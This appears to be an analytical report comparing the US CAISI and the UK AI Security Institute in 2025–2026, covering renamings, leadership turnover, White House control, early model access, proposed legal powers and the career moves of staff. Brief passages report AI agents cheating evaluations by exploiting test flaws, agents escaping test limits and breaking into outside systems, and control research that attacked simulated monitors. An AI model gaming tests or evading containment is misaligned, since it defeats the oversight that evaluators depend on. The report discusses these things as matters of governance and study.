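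These assessments closely match the center's June 2025 duties. They measure how far China is behind, which concerns national competition, and they address a security risk, since criminals can use an open-weight model without a company watching them. Politics may not be the only reason the center chose these models. It can download an open-weight model and publish its findings without asking anyone, whereas an American developer that disliked the publicity could stop giving it early access to new models.

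CAISI also published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The British institute found such cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A standards agency has good reason to study cheating because it makes test scores unreliable. Cheating is also a simple case of a model not doing what its users intended, so some research of interest to the alignment community continued in the United States as work on measurement.

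### Retreat, relabelling or narrowing

The argument that the governments retreated from safety starts with the commitments they dropped. Britain gave up research on bias, which was already harming people, and the American statement no longer mentioned human rights or the international network of safety institutes. Official wording also affects who applies for jobs and which projects managers approve, so it can weaken a field before any budget changes. Britain's published work contradicts this argument except on bias. The argument is more convincing for the United States, where the new duties omit loss of control and no comparable body of public research shows that work on it continued.

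A more optimistic view is that the new names protected the work. Both governments had inherited an institute founded by their political opponents, and in Washington "safety" had become associated with regulation and censorship. Changing a name is easy, and it gives a minister a reason to defend a body that might otherwise look like the last government's project. The reported American draft supports this view, as do Kyle's promise that the work wouldn't change and the growth of British alignment research. But none of this shows that the institutes needed protecting, especially in Britain, where ministers had faced much less hostility to the word "safety". The American center's work has also changed, since its public effort now goes to Chinese models.

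The remaining possibility is that both institutes narrowed their focus towards national security. Each government kept the dangers that its defence and intelligence agencies recognised, Britain added crime, and the United States added foreign rivals. This fits the American center better, because its duties and its published assessments changed in the same direction. Britain's announcement also narrowed its institute's focus, but the institute's research agenda widened again within three months, and it published nothing mainly about cyber for the rest of that year.

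That last piece of evidence is weaker than it looks, because the AI Security Institute keeps much of its work private. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. It had mainly shared the results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its research agenda omits the details of its work on chemistry and biology. Security results are the most likely to stay secret, while a paper on overseeing AI agents is usually safe to publish. The blog therefore probably understates the institute's work on weapons, cyber attacks and crime. It can show that alignment research continued after the renaming, but not what share of staff time went to that research.

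The American record is even thinner because the center leads only unclassified evaluations, it can test a company's model without publishing the results, and its publications halted in 2026. Its public assessments show that it took up the new duty of studying foreign models, but not whether it stopped looking for dangerous behaviour in American ones.

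## Layoffs, leadership changes and political control

Three directors left the American center between February 2025 and July 2026. By November it still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The British institute also changed directors in those years and moved to a different department, but it kept publishing and its budget grew.

### The American institute in early 2025

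Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after President Trump took office and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Kelly had worked on economic policy in Biden's White House. People with that background often leave when the presidency changes parties, so her departure is weak evidence of what the new administration planned for the institute.

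A few days later, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. Vice President Vance led the American delegation, which did not include the institute's staff. Less than three months earlier, the institute had hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco, so its absence from Paris was a clear loss of standing. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration, but the British institute was not harmed.

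The threat to jobs was more serious. That month the administration told agencies across the government to dismiss probationary employees, because agencies can remove them with fewer formalities than permanent staff. Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people and that the institute would be badly affected because most of its staff were new.

Those reports described a plan, and the dismissals NIST made in March 2025 affected far fewer than 500 probationary employees. NIST did not say how many of them worked at the institute. Losing everyone on probation would have left the institute with few people for the six duties that Lutnick gave it in June, so most of its probationary employees probably kept their jobs, at least at first. ABC News mentions departures from the center without saying how many people left, when, or whether they chose to go.

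### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, who had worked on alignment research at OpenAI, became the center's director in April 2026. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed him out four days after he started because of his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration.

Links between an AI company and the head of the body that tests its models are a reasonable concern. Britain faced the same problem with Ian Hogarth, who sold his stake in Anthropic, and with the staff it recruited from AI companies. But the reported objection to Burns was his connection to one company that had fallen out with the government, and officials could have learned of that connection before they hired him. The Commerce Department and the White House had probably not agreed on his appointment.

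Burns lost his job because of an objection from more senior officials, whereas Paul Christiano had kept his two years earlier despite reported objections from NIST's own staff.

Chris Fall, who took over the same month, was a much safer choice politically. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) describes a career managing government science, including three years at the Department of Energy, where Fall ran the Office of Science. He had most recently advised the deputy commerce secretary. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after about three months.

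The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation but gave no reason. An official told reporters that everyone had understood the job to be temporary from the start. Bennet reports that Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, had spent the previous few weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job, which supports the official's account. However, a temporary director normally stays until a successor is ready, and Fall left before the department had one.

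Raman became acting director while continuing to run NIST. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later, they had not named one, and Raman was still running the center part-time alongside NIST, whose budget was about 200 times larger.

The vacancy came at a bad time for the center's influence. David Sacks had stepped down as White House AI adviser in March, and PYMNTS reported in July that nobody had replaced him. The White House had also announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities. It did not name the center among the agencies developing the clearinghouse, although finding such vulnerabilities in AI models was one of the center's main jobs.

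### The halt in publication

The center published assessments of two Chinese models in July. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped releasing reports, and ABC News found in November that it had not resumed.

By November, the gap in the center's publications was more than three months long. A few quiet weeks in summer would mean little for such a small team, but this gap was longer, and the center had plenty to write about in that time, including several major model releases by AI companies and a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems.

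Neither the center nor the White House has publicly explained the halt. It began around the time Fall left, so the lack of a permanent director may have slowed decisions about what to release. That can't be the whole explanation, because Raman could approve publications himself. The center may also have moved to confidential work for other agencies, or officials may have held reports back, but the public evidence doesn't favour either possibility.

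The halt makes it harder to judge everything else about the center, because nobody outside government can check an AI test that the center doesn't publish. ABC News compares the center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data. Car buyers, manufacturers and independent engineers can use those results, and they would notice if the agency went easy on a favoured company.

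### Reports of White House control

*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 12 October 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three unnamed senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

The same report indicates that the White House was involved well before October. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April, the month Burns was removed. The published accounts don't give exact dates, so the invitation may have come before the removal, or Lutnick may have made it afterward to prevent another dispute of that kind.

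On 8 November, ABC News reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could be a first step in the October plan, a reduced version of it or a separate arrangement. The center formally remained part of NIST.

| Claim about the center | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Fall resigned and Raman became acting director | A named Commerce Department spokesperson |
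| Fall's job was always temporary | An unnamed department official |
| Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center | An unnamed senior department official |
| Three officials would move to the White House | An unnamed White House official |
| Officials received a request to report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former government officials |

Most of the account of political control relies on anonymous sources whose motives readers can't check. Their claims are still fairly credible together, because sources from the White House, the Commerce Department and people who had left government broadly agree. Their explanations deserve more caution. For example, the White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, but an official who wanted the White House to control the center would have reason to say that.

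Critics of the change fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The administration wants American AI companies to lead the world, so it would not welcome a report of a serious flaw in a leading American model. An informal arrangement adds to the risk because it may leave no written instruction for Congress to ask about.

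But the center's independence was already limited. No law protects it, though ABC News calls it an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Its previous supervisor, Lutnick, was a political appointee who had told it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. Moving control from one group of political appointees to another is a smaller change than taking it away from scientists.

Supporters of the change think that working closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. The case for more attention is quite good, because a finding is more useful if it reaches the people deciding what to do about a model. In September the White House wanted American agencies to review new models before British testers saw them. It had also just asked AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact, without explaining how it would check compliance. The center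 was an obvious candidate to do both the reviews and the checks.

The case for more money is weaker, because the White House had already requested a large increase for the center before any of these reports, and Congress makes the final decision. Losing three senior people would also hurt such a small team, unless they kept leading the testing from their new offices.

Another difficulty is the number of people in charge. In early October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that the job extends to domestic technology and economic policy. If the accounts are right, Lutnick, Raman, Kratsios and Cairncross were all above the center, and Clayton coordinated AI policy across the government, but the center still had no full-time director.

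### British continuity, with some turnover

The British institute went through a change of governing party before the American one did. Labour won the general election of July 2024, eight months after Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute. Keir Starmer's government kept it, renamed it and gave it a four-year budget. Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, moved it closer to his own office.

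Politicians have praised the institute across party lines, even while disagreeing about regulation. Burnham credited Sunak with founding it and called it "a global asset" when he appeared before MPs on 30 November 2026, according to Byrne's transcript. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), a peer praised the institute while accusing Labour of stalling on its promise to regulate the most powerful models.

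Ollie Ilott, the first director, was succeeded by Adam Beaumont, the former GCHQ official, who was interim director in early 2026. Henry de Zoete took over in August, and by the end of November he and Burnikell were signing letters together as the institute's directors. Britain also relied on a temporary head for a while, but running the institute was his full-time job.

The two governments treated political ties differently. A Labour government chose De Zoete even though he had worked for Conservative ministers and advised Sunak on AI. Four months earlier, the White House had reportedly removed Burns over a connection to a company.

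In about ten weeks, the institute changed its department, its director and its head of technology. Jade Leung gave up her two full-time jobs at the end of September, and the Cabinet Office cited personal circumstances. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to a newer government AI taskforce, unrelated to the 2023 one.

Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist, has also moved to an advisory role, so the institute's two best-known recruits from AI companies no longer run its technical work full-time. It has kept their knowledge and reputation, but its continuity depends more on the staff below them, about whom very little is public.

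The institute could also be slow to answer to Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete dated 7 September, Byrne (2026) complained that MPs had asked to meet the institute in July and had received no confirmation until that week, when the institute suggested a date on which Parliament was not sitting. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," Byrne wrote. The delay coincided with the change of department and director, which may explain it. The institute gave evidence on 13 October, so the problem was much less serious than the American halt in publication, but legislators in both countries were seeking answers from their testing bodies in late summer 2026.

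### Seventeen days without early access

The clearest threat to the British institute's work came in late September, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American agencies had finished reviewing them. The stated reason, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), was to make sure that American systems were secure before they were shared with partners.

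The administration soon changed its mind and let developers give Britain early access again, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption had lasted 17 days, and concluded that the institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted.

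Seventeen days can be most of the time between finishing a model and releasing it, though it is short compared with the time it takes to develop one. The request also shows that the institute is vulnerable because it depends on American companies, which have to consider what their own government wants. Neither a large budget nor support from both main British parties can remove this weakness.

### Whether expertise without powers is enough

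By then, British politicians were arguing about whether the institute needed legal powers. In a letter to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, the chair of the Commons science committee raised a July incident in which OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

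Narayan was reluctant to legislate at first. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he argued at Labour's autumn conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

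John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, said Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners usually enforce their rights by suing, he said, and training on unlicensed material is unlikely to be a crime. More importantly, a ban on building such models in Britain would not affect models that companies build in California and sell in Britain, which are the ones the institute tests.

On 12 October the minister sounded more open to legislation. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" and compared the present to 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison supports building up expertise, but it also supports giving the institute powers, because the first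 inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills and the institute's experts have no right of entry.

Within days the government proposed something closer to such a right. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that ministers added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

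Smith objected that ministers had introduced such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine them. She also warned that Britain depends on foreign models and could lose early access to them. According to research she cites from the Centre for the Governance of AI, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. Her complaint about scrutiny is strong. The figures are weaker evidence for her warning about access, because Britain had no compulsory testing when those delays occurred, so they can't show its effect.

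The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a different conclusion on 18 November. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of a right of access to models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of any power to halt a deployment. It considered a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and argued that a government answerable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable.

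This leaves open who should hold the powers. If the institute became a regulator, companies might tell it less and send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend. Ministers could instead give the powers to another body and let the institute advise it, which would keep the research separate from enforcement. But that body would need enough experts of its own to understand the advice, and Britain has struggled to hire even one such team.

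Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to make the institute less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help British testing companies grow, set requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, and lead research on neglected problems such as how to trace what AI agents do. The institute could still do this work after another American request. But if it rarely saw the newest models, it would gradually become less useful as a source of warnings, which ministers have valued most.

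Legal powers might not have solved the problem in September either. OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a British law that conflicted with a White House request, and their main offices, staff and largest government customer are in the United States.

### Why the American center was more fragile

Both countries' institutes lacked a founding statute and legal powers and relied on voluntary access, so these conditions alone cannot explain why their outcomes differed. With only two cases and dozens of differences between them, the comparison cannot establish what caused the American center's troubles.

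Weak job protection doesn't explain the American departures well either. American agencies could easily dismiss probationary staff, and most British employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. The British institute was eight months old when Labour took office, so many of its recruits from outside government were vulnerable too. But the new American administration set out to dismiss recent recruits, and the new British one did not. The best-documented American departures were also those of directors, whose jobs depended more on political support than on employment law.

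In the United States, the bills to make the center permanent had support from both parties, but the center lacked dependable backing from the executive. Cross-party support alone therefore does not explain the difference between the two countries. In Britain, the same party normally controls the government and the House of Commons, so support in Parliament usually brings support from ministers. American legislators from both parties can agree that a body matters and still be unable to stop the president's staff from removing its director.

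By autumn 2026 both bodies were close to the head of government, so closeness alone does not work as a general explanation. When and how the relationship began may matter. The Taskforce's chair reported to the prime minister from the start, and later prime ministers treated the institute as a source of advice. The White House seems to have intervened in the American center after a series of problems, at least one of which it had reportedly caused.

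Multi-year funding explains more, but mainly differences in size. The American center's flat yearly appropriation kept it small enough that a few departures hurt it. Funding doesn't explain Burns's removal, or why the British institute survived the 2024 election. The institute's four-year settlement came a year after the election, and Labour had inherited only a conditional promise when it took office.

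In Washington, the word "safety" had become tied to the previous administration's policies, which may explain the hostility of early 2025. In Britain, Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told the chair of the science committee that the new name better described the institute's existing focus, and he intended to keep the institute. Both governments dropped the word, but the American center's worst year for leadership began ten months after its renaming. By then, the reported quarrels were about Anthropic and who controlled the center.

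Another possible explanation, given those quarrels, is that the United States has far more at stake in the results. The American center tests models from companies that are among the country's most valuable, lobby its government and sometimes fight with it, so choosing the center's director can look like taking sides. Britain has no developer of comparable general-purpose models. Its ministers can welcome a report that embarrasses OpenAI or Anthropic without harming a British company, which may have made it easier for both parties to leave the institute alone.

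## Career moves and advice for people in evaluation

Eight people who helped lead or staff the two institutes have since made publicly documented career moves. One took a job at an AI company, and one joined the board of the nonprofit that controls another AI company. The other six went to universities, nonprofits, other government work or projects of their own.

### Where people went

| Person | Role | When | Next step |
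|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | UK, research planning | Early 2024 | University work and advocacy |
| Rumman Chowdhury | UK, social harms | By February 2024 | Own projects |
| Yarin Gal | UK, first research director | Unclear | Oxford, where he had kept his post |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US, first director | February 2025 | Anthropic |
| A strategist | UK | 2026 | Chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation |
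| Geoffrey Irving | UK, chief scientist | 2026 | A new alignment nonprofit, plus advising the institute |
| Jade Leung | UK, chief technology officer | September 2026 | Vice-chair of the institute and government adviser |
| Paul Christiano | US, head of AI safety, then senior adviser | September 2026 | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |

Elizabeth Kelly's move from the US institute to Anthropic is the clearest case of someone leaving a testing body for a company it tested. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, and she left on 5 February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). She has since become Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*). Nothing public suggests that she favoured Anthropic while in government, and she left after the presidency changed parties.

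Irving gave family reasons for leaving. In *Reflections on AISI* he called the institute his favourite job so far and said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area and would start a nonprofit for alignment research there. People don't always give all their reasons in public, but Irving and Leung both left full-time jobs at an institute whose budget was growing, so it seems unlikely that politics forced them out.

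The table has little information about ordinary staff because governments issue press releases about directors, while an engineer's move to an AI company is recorded only in an online profile. Even for leaders, the record is patchy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* announced the last members of a seven-person leadership team in April 2024. The later moves of Kelly and Christiano drew far more coverage than those of colleagues such as Adam Russell, the chief vision officer.

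Departures since 2025 are also hard to interpret because AI companies were offering very high salaries. Comparing how quickly people left the two institutes could help separate the effect of pay from the effect of politics, since the same companies were trying to hire from both, but only the American one lost three directors in eighteen months. Neither institute seems to have published the figures needed for this comparison.

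### How many alignment researchers enter government

Training programmes might give a broader picture, since many alignment researchers go through one. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, places about 120 fellows with mentors in each cohort, and about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round. It surveyed former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 and analysed 106 of the 123 responses. The survey data include whether each person worked for a government, but the published results don't include the number who did.

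MATS's published employer figures are hard to use. In the latest cohort, 94% of 18 respondents were classified as working for an AI safety organisation and 100% as working for a leading AI company. Either the categories overlap heavily or the answers were sorted incorrectly. MATS also warns that fellows who are doing well and still feel attached to the programme are more likely to respond.

An earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, provides a baseline from 2024. It covers 72 former fellows, 46% of those MATS asked. Some people trained in alignment go on to build more capable models. Three former fellows described their jobs as "working/interning on AI capabilities", and two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Two of the three answered too late to be included in the survey's statistics, so these responses can't be used to calculate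 a rate.

The institutes' size limits the share of former fellows they could hire. The UK institute has slightly more than 100 technical staff, fewer people than MATS takes in one cohort, and the US center can probably afford about 20. In June 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board page *UK Government, AI Security Institute* listed six open roles. Even if former fellows had filled all six, most of a single cohort would have had to find work elsewhere. Other parts of government also hire AI specialists, but very few civil service jobs involve testing models.

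### How political risk reaches an employee

An employee meets political risk as a change in the terms of the job, and those terms differ between the two countries.

| What can go wrong | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Early dismissal | Little protection in the first two years, but no reported purge | Probation of one or two years, and mass dismissals of probationers in 2025 |
| Hiring stops | The institute kept recruiting | A federal hiring freeze in January 2025, then temporary budgets |
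| The subject changes | Ministers ended work on bias | Duties moved towards foreign models and "demonstrable" risks |
| Work stays unpublished | Much of it does, though the blog continues | No new public reports since July 2026 |
| Nationality | Almost any for technical jobs, with residence rules for clearance | US citizenship for most federal jobs |

Both institutes can take people on loan from other employers. People on loan have a job to go back to, but managers can easily shrink a team by letting the loans expire. Neither institute appears to publish how many of its people are on loans or fixed terms.

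Nationality rules make the British institute easier for a foreigner to join than the American one. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American interviewed by The New York Times, went to the British institute after Harvard instead of joining a San Francisco company. He leads its red team, which attacks models' safeguards. A young British researcher could not easily make the opposite move. According to *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, most federal roles require citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or travel there regularly.

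In the United States, a previous employer can also count against someone. Accounts differ on how Collin Burns lost the CAISI director's job in April 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing his joining paperwork, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

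The second account is more worrying for alignment researchers, because Anthropic and its rivals employ many of the people who know how to test advanced models. There is no evidence that anyone applied the same standard to junior staff, but a candidate who has worked at Anthropic would have good reason to ask whether it applies to them before resigning from another job.

Staff may also feel less free to talk. The two former officials who told ABC News about the center's informal reporting to the White House asked for anonymity to protect current employees from repercussions. Their fear is weaker evidence than a documented case of punishment.

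Unpublished work affects a career more slowly. A university considering a former tester wants to read their papers, and a confidential report doesn't help. AI companies can judge this work, because the institute sends them its findings and they may have spent weeks fixing problems the tester found. Secrecy could therefore push people towards jobs at the companies they used to test. This is a guess based on how the work is organised, since nobody has published data on it.

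A researcher who leaves a job paying $1 million a year for a two-year "tour of duty" at the British institute gives up roughly $1.6 million, even at the institute's maximum salary of about $195,000. If ministers drop the subject after the first year, the researcher has already lost half of that money.

### The case for joining

Most of the enthusiasm comes from people who have worked at the British institute. In *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*, a 2026 discussion thread, Bloom argued for joining his team there whether or not politicians want to act on AI risk. If they do, a government that already knows which rules would work can do a great deal of good. Bloom thought this less likely, but said government would matter most in that case. If politicians show little interest, the institute can still push companies towards better safeguards by showing that the existing ones fail.

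The argument is useful because it holds even if ministers don't listen, but it depends on the institute still having staff and access to models in the second kind of future. If political interest collapsed, the institute might lose its budget too. The American center is a partial example, since it stopped publishing while Congress kept its funding flat.

Irving argues more from his own experience. Within days of arriving, he helped check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made at the 2024 summit. He described many other cases in which research informed policy, but this happened mostly in private, so outsiders can't verify his account. He also thought the institute's successes had won it more freedom from ordinary civil service procedures.

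By his own account, he began by spending about 80% of his time on one technical subject, safety cases, and by the end was spending about 80% on broad advice across the institute. Senior researchers who want to work on a single research problem may not enjoy being promoted there.

Bloom was recruiting for his team when he wrote, and Irving partly for his own replacement, so their claims about influence deserve some skepticism. Irving, though, had already decided to leave and had less reason than most employees to flatter the institute.

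Access to unreleased models used to be one of the strongest attractions of working at the institute. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. About two weeks later, news emerged of the White House's request to keep new models from British testers. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this later episode as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The institute can therefore lose access through a company's own decision as well as through pressure from Washington.

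Government testers also see less of each model than its developers do. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their leading models. Irving conceded that work requiring full-scale training runs, or full access to the internals of the newest models, is easiest to do at a company. Testers at the institute can instead compare models from several rival companies. A researcher who mainly wants the deepest access would probably be better off working for a developer.

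The skills transfer well. When the institute began its research on AI control, no company had such defences, so the institute's researchers simulated them and attacked the simulations. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind. People who spent those years learning to defeat them should find it easy to get hired, at least while the companies keep investing in safety.

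### The case against relying on it

The warnings are mostly about AI jobs in the US government. 80,000 Hours lists low job security, high turnover and long hours among the drawbacks, and says many of these jobs are open only to people whose party holds power. It also rates them as more likely to cause accidental harm than most other work on AI governance. On the positive side, officials are already in place when a brief chance to change policy appears, and they can help put policies into practice, which is often harder than thinking of them.

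*The US AI policy landscape*, another career guide, advises people early in their careers not to specialise narrowly in AI if doing so would keep them from gaining networks, credentials and policy skills that other employers value. It rates the Executive Office of the President as an especially influential place to work, despite its political turnover. By that reasoning, the administration's reported plan to move three senior officials from the US center to the White House could give them more influence but less job security.

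The advice against specialising suits a policy analyst better than a model tester. If the center closed, an analyst who knew only AI evaluation policy would struggle to find similar work, but an engineer who could break a model's safeguards could go to a company, a nonprofit or the British institute.

The two sets of advice therefore conflict less than they seem to. A technical researcher considering a job in London can take Irving and Bloom's arguments fairly seriously while asking about publication rights and access. An American considering the center in late 2026 would be joining a body with no permanent director and no final budget. The job could still suit someone who wants a career in government anyway and has savings or another employer to return to. It looks like a poor choice for someone whose plan depends on publishing research there within a year.

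### How the advice changed

Advice from before 2025 dealt more with whether governance was worth entering. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, written as ChatGPT was drawing attention to the subject, described which strategies would work as the main uncertainty and growing public concern as an opportunity for new policy. When Irving explained in 2024 why he had joined, he was also addressing technical people considering a "similar leap" into their first government job.

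When he left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he believed that most of the research worth doing belonged inside companies. By 2026 he had changed his mind and called this "a bad take". He now thought that company safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of approaches, partly because of groupthink, and that independent organisations are needed to try others. He valued the institute partly as one of those organisations, whether or not it belonged to a government.

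That change makes the advice less dependent on politics, but it also weakens the case for joining the civil service, since a nonprofit can do independent research too. Irving's next job is at a nonprofit, but he wrote that the range of useful things the institute could do had seemed to shrink after 2024 and had recently "expanded enormously".

Advice from before and after 2025 suggests that the practical questions for technical people have changed from whether to work for a government to which government to work for, and for how long. There are too few pieces of advice from either period to represent the opinion of the whole field.

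### Moves to AI companies

The best-documented argument about such moves concerned someone who never worked at either institute. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, and was an unpaid adviser to the prime minister on AI. Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025) records a minister's answer that Clifford had declared his outside interests and agreed measures for possible conflicts. He gave up the advisory role that year but remained chair of ARIA.

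Anthropic's appointment of Clifford as managing director for international affairs became public on 2 September 2026. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reports that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, including Britain's. He planned to remain ARIA's chair.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter to the AI minister two days later (House of Commons). She asked what assessment officials had made, how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by keeping the person out of the relevant decisions. Clifford decided on 6 September to resign.

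The next day Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, sent the business secretary six questions. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he asked whether the government would publish its assessments and review its rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and had decided in August that he could hold both positions if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. He would now remain as chair until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards.

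McDonald also asked officials for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. This fell short of the review of rules on job moves that Byrne had requested, and it did not answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* had made a similar criticism before the reply arrived, that the resignation dealt with one man's conflict but left the process unchanged. The dates support the critics, since officials had a month to consider the arrangement in private and approved it, but it ended four days after it became public.

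Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced on 9 September, raises the issue for someone who tested models for a government. The foundation controls OpenAI and owns a significant stake in it. It said Christiano is a senior technical adviser at the US center and would recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He would also sit on the foundation's safety committee and observe the company's board without a vote. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards, which makes his role in the company sound larger than it is.

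The recusal is broad enough to address the most obvious danger, that he might judge models from OpenAI or its competitors. It also keeps one of the center's best-known evaluators from doing the center's main work. In 2024, by contrast, he left Anthropic's oversight body when he entered government, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026).

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he was joining because he thought better oversight at OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. His rough personal estimates of that risk were 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He did not think the industry was on course to make it acceptably low, and said that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify. Anyone who accepts his estimates has a strong reason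 to work where decisions about that risk are made, which in 2026 was often inside companies.

Critics worry more about the general pattern. Financial News reported suspicions that companies were hiring from government to influence regulation. Its other examples include Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026, and Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister and now advises Anthropic. Like Clifford, both worked on policy and did not test models.

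A former policy adviser brings a company contacts and an understanding of how ministers think. A former tester may know what the next evaluation will contain, and could help a model pass it without making the model any safer. An adviser's contacts could stay valuable for years, but a tester's knowledge probably goes out of date faster because institutes have to keep rewriting their tests as models improve. A fairly short ban on related work might therefore be enough for testers.

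The hope of a company job can also affect people before they leave. Bloom argued that this matters little among the institute's senior staff, since many could already be working for a leading developer and have chosen not to. He admitted that it might motivate junior colleagues. He also thought that the pressures to overstate and understate risks roughly cancelled out, though that would be hard for outsiders to check. Senior people do move later, as Kelly and Christiano did, but neither case is evidence that they went easy on anyone.

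Stricter rules would make recruitment harder. Companies offer much of the best-paid work in the field, so a long ban on joining them would make a government job harder to afford, especially for a junior researcher without savings. In Washington, where Burns reportedly lost a post because of his previous employer, evaluators would then face barriers both to entering government and to leaving it for a company.
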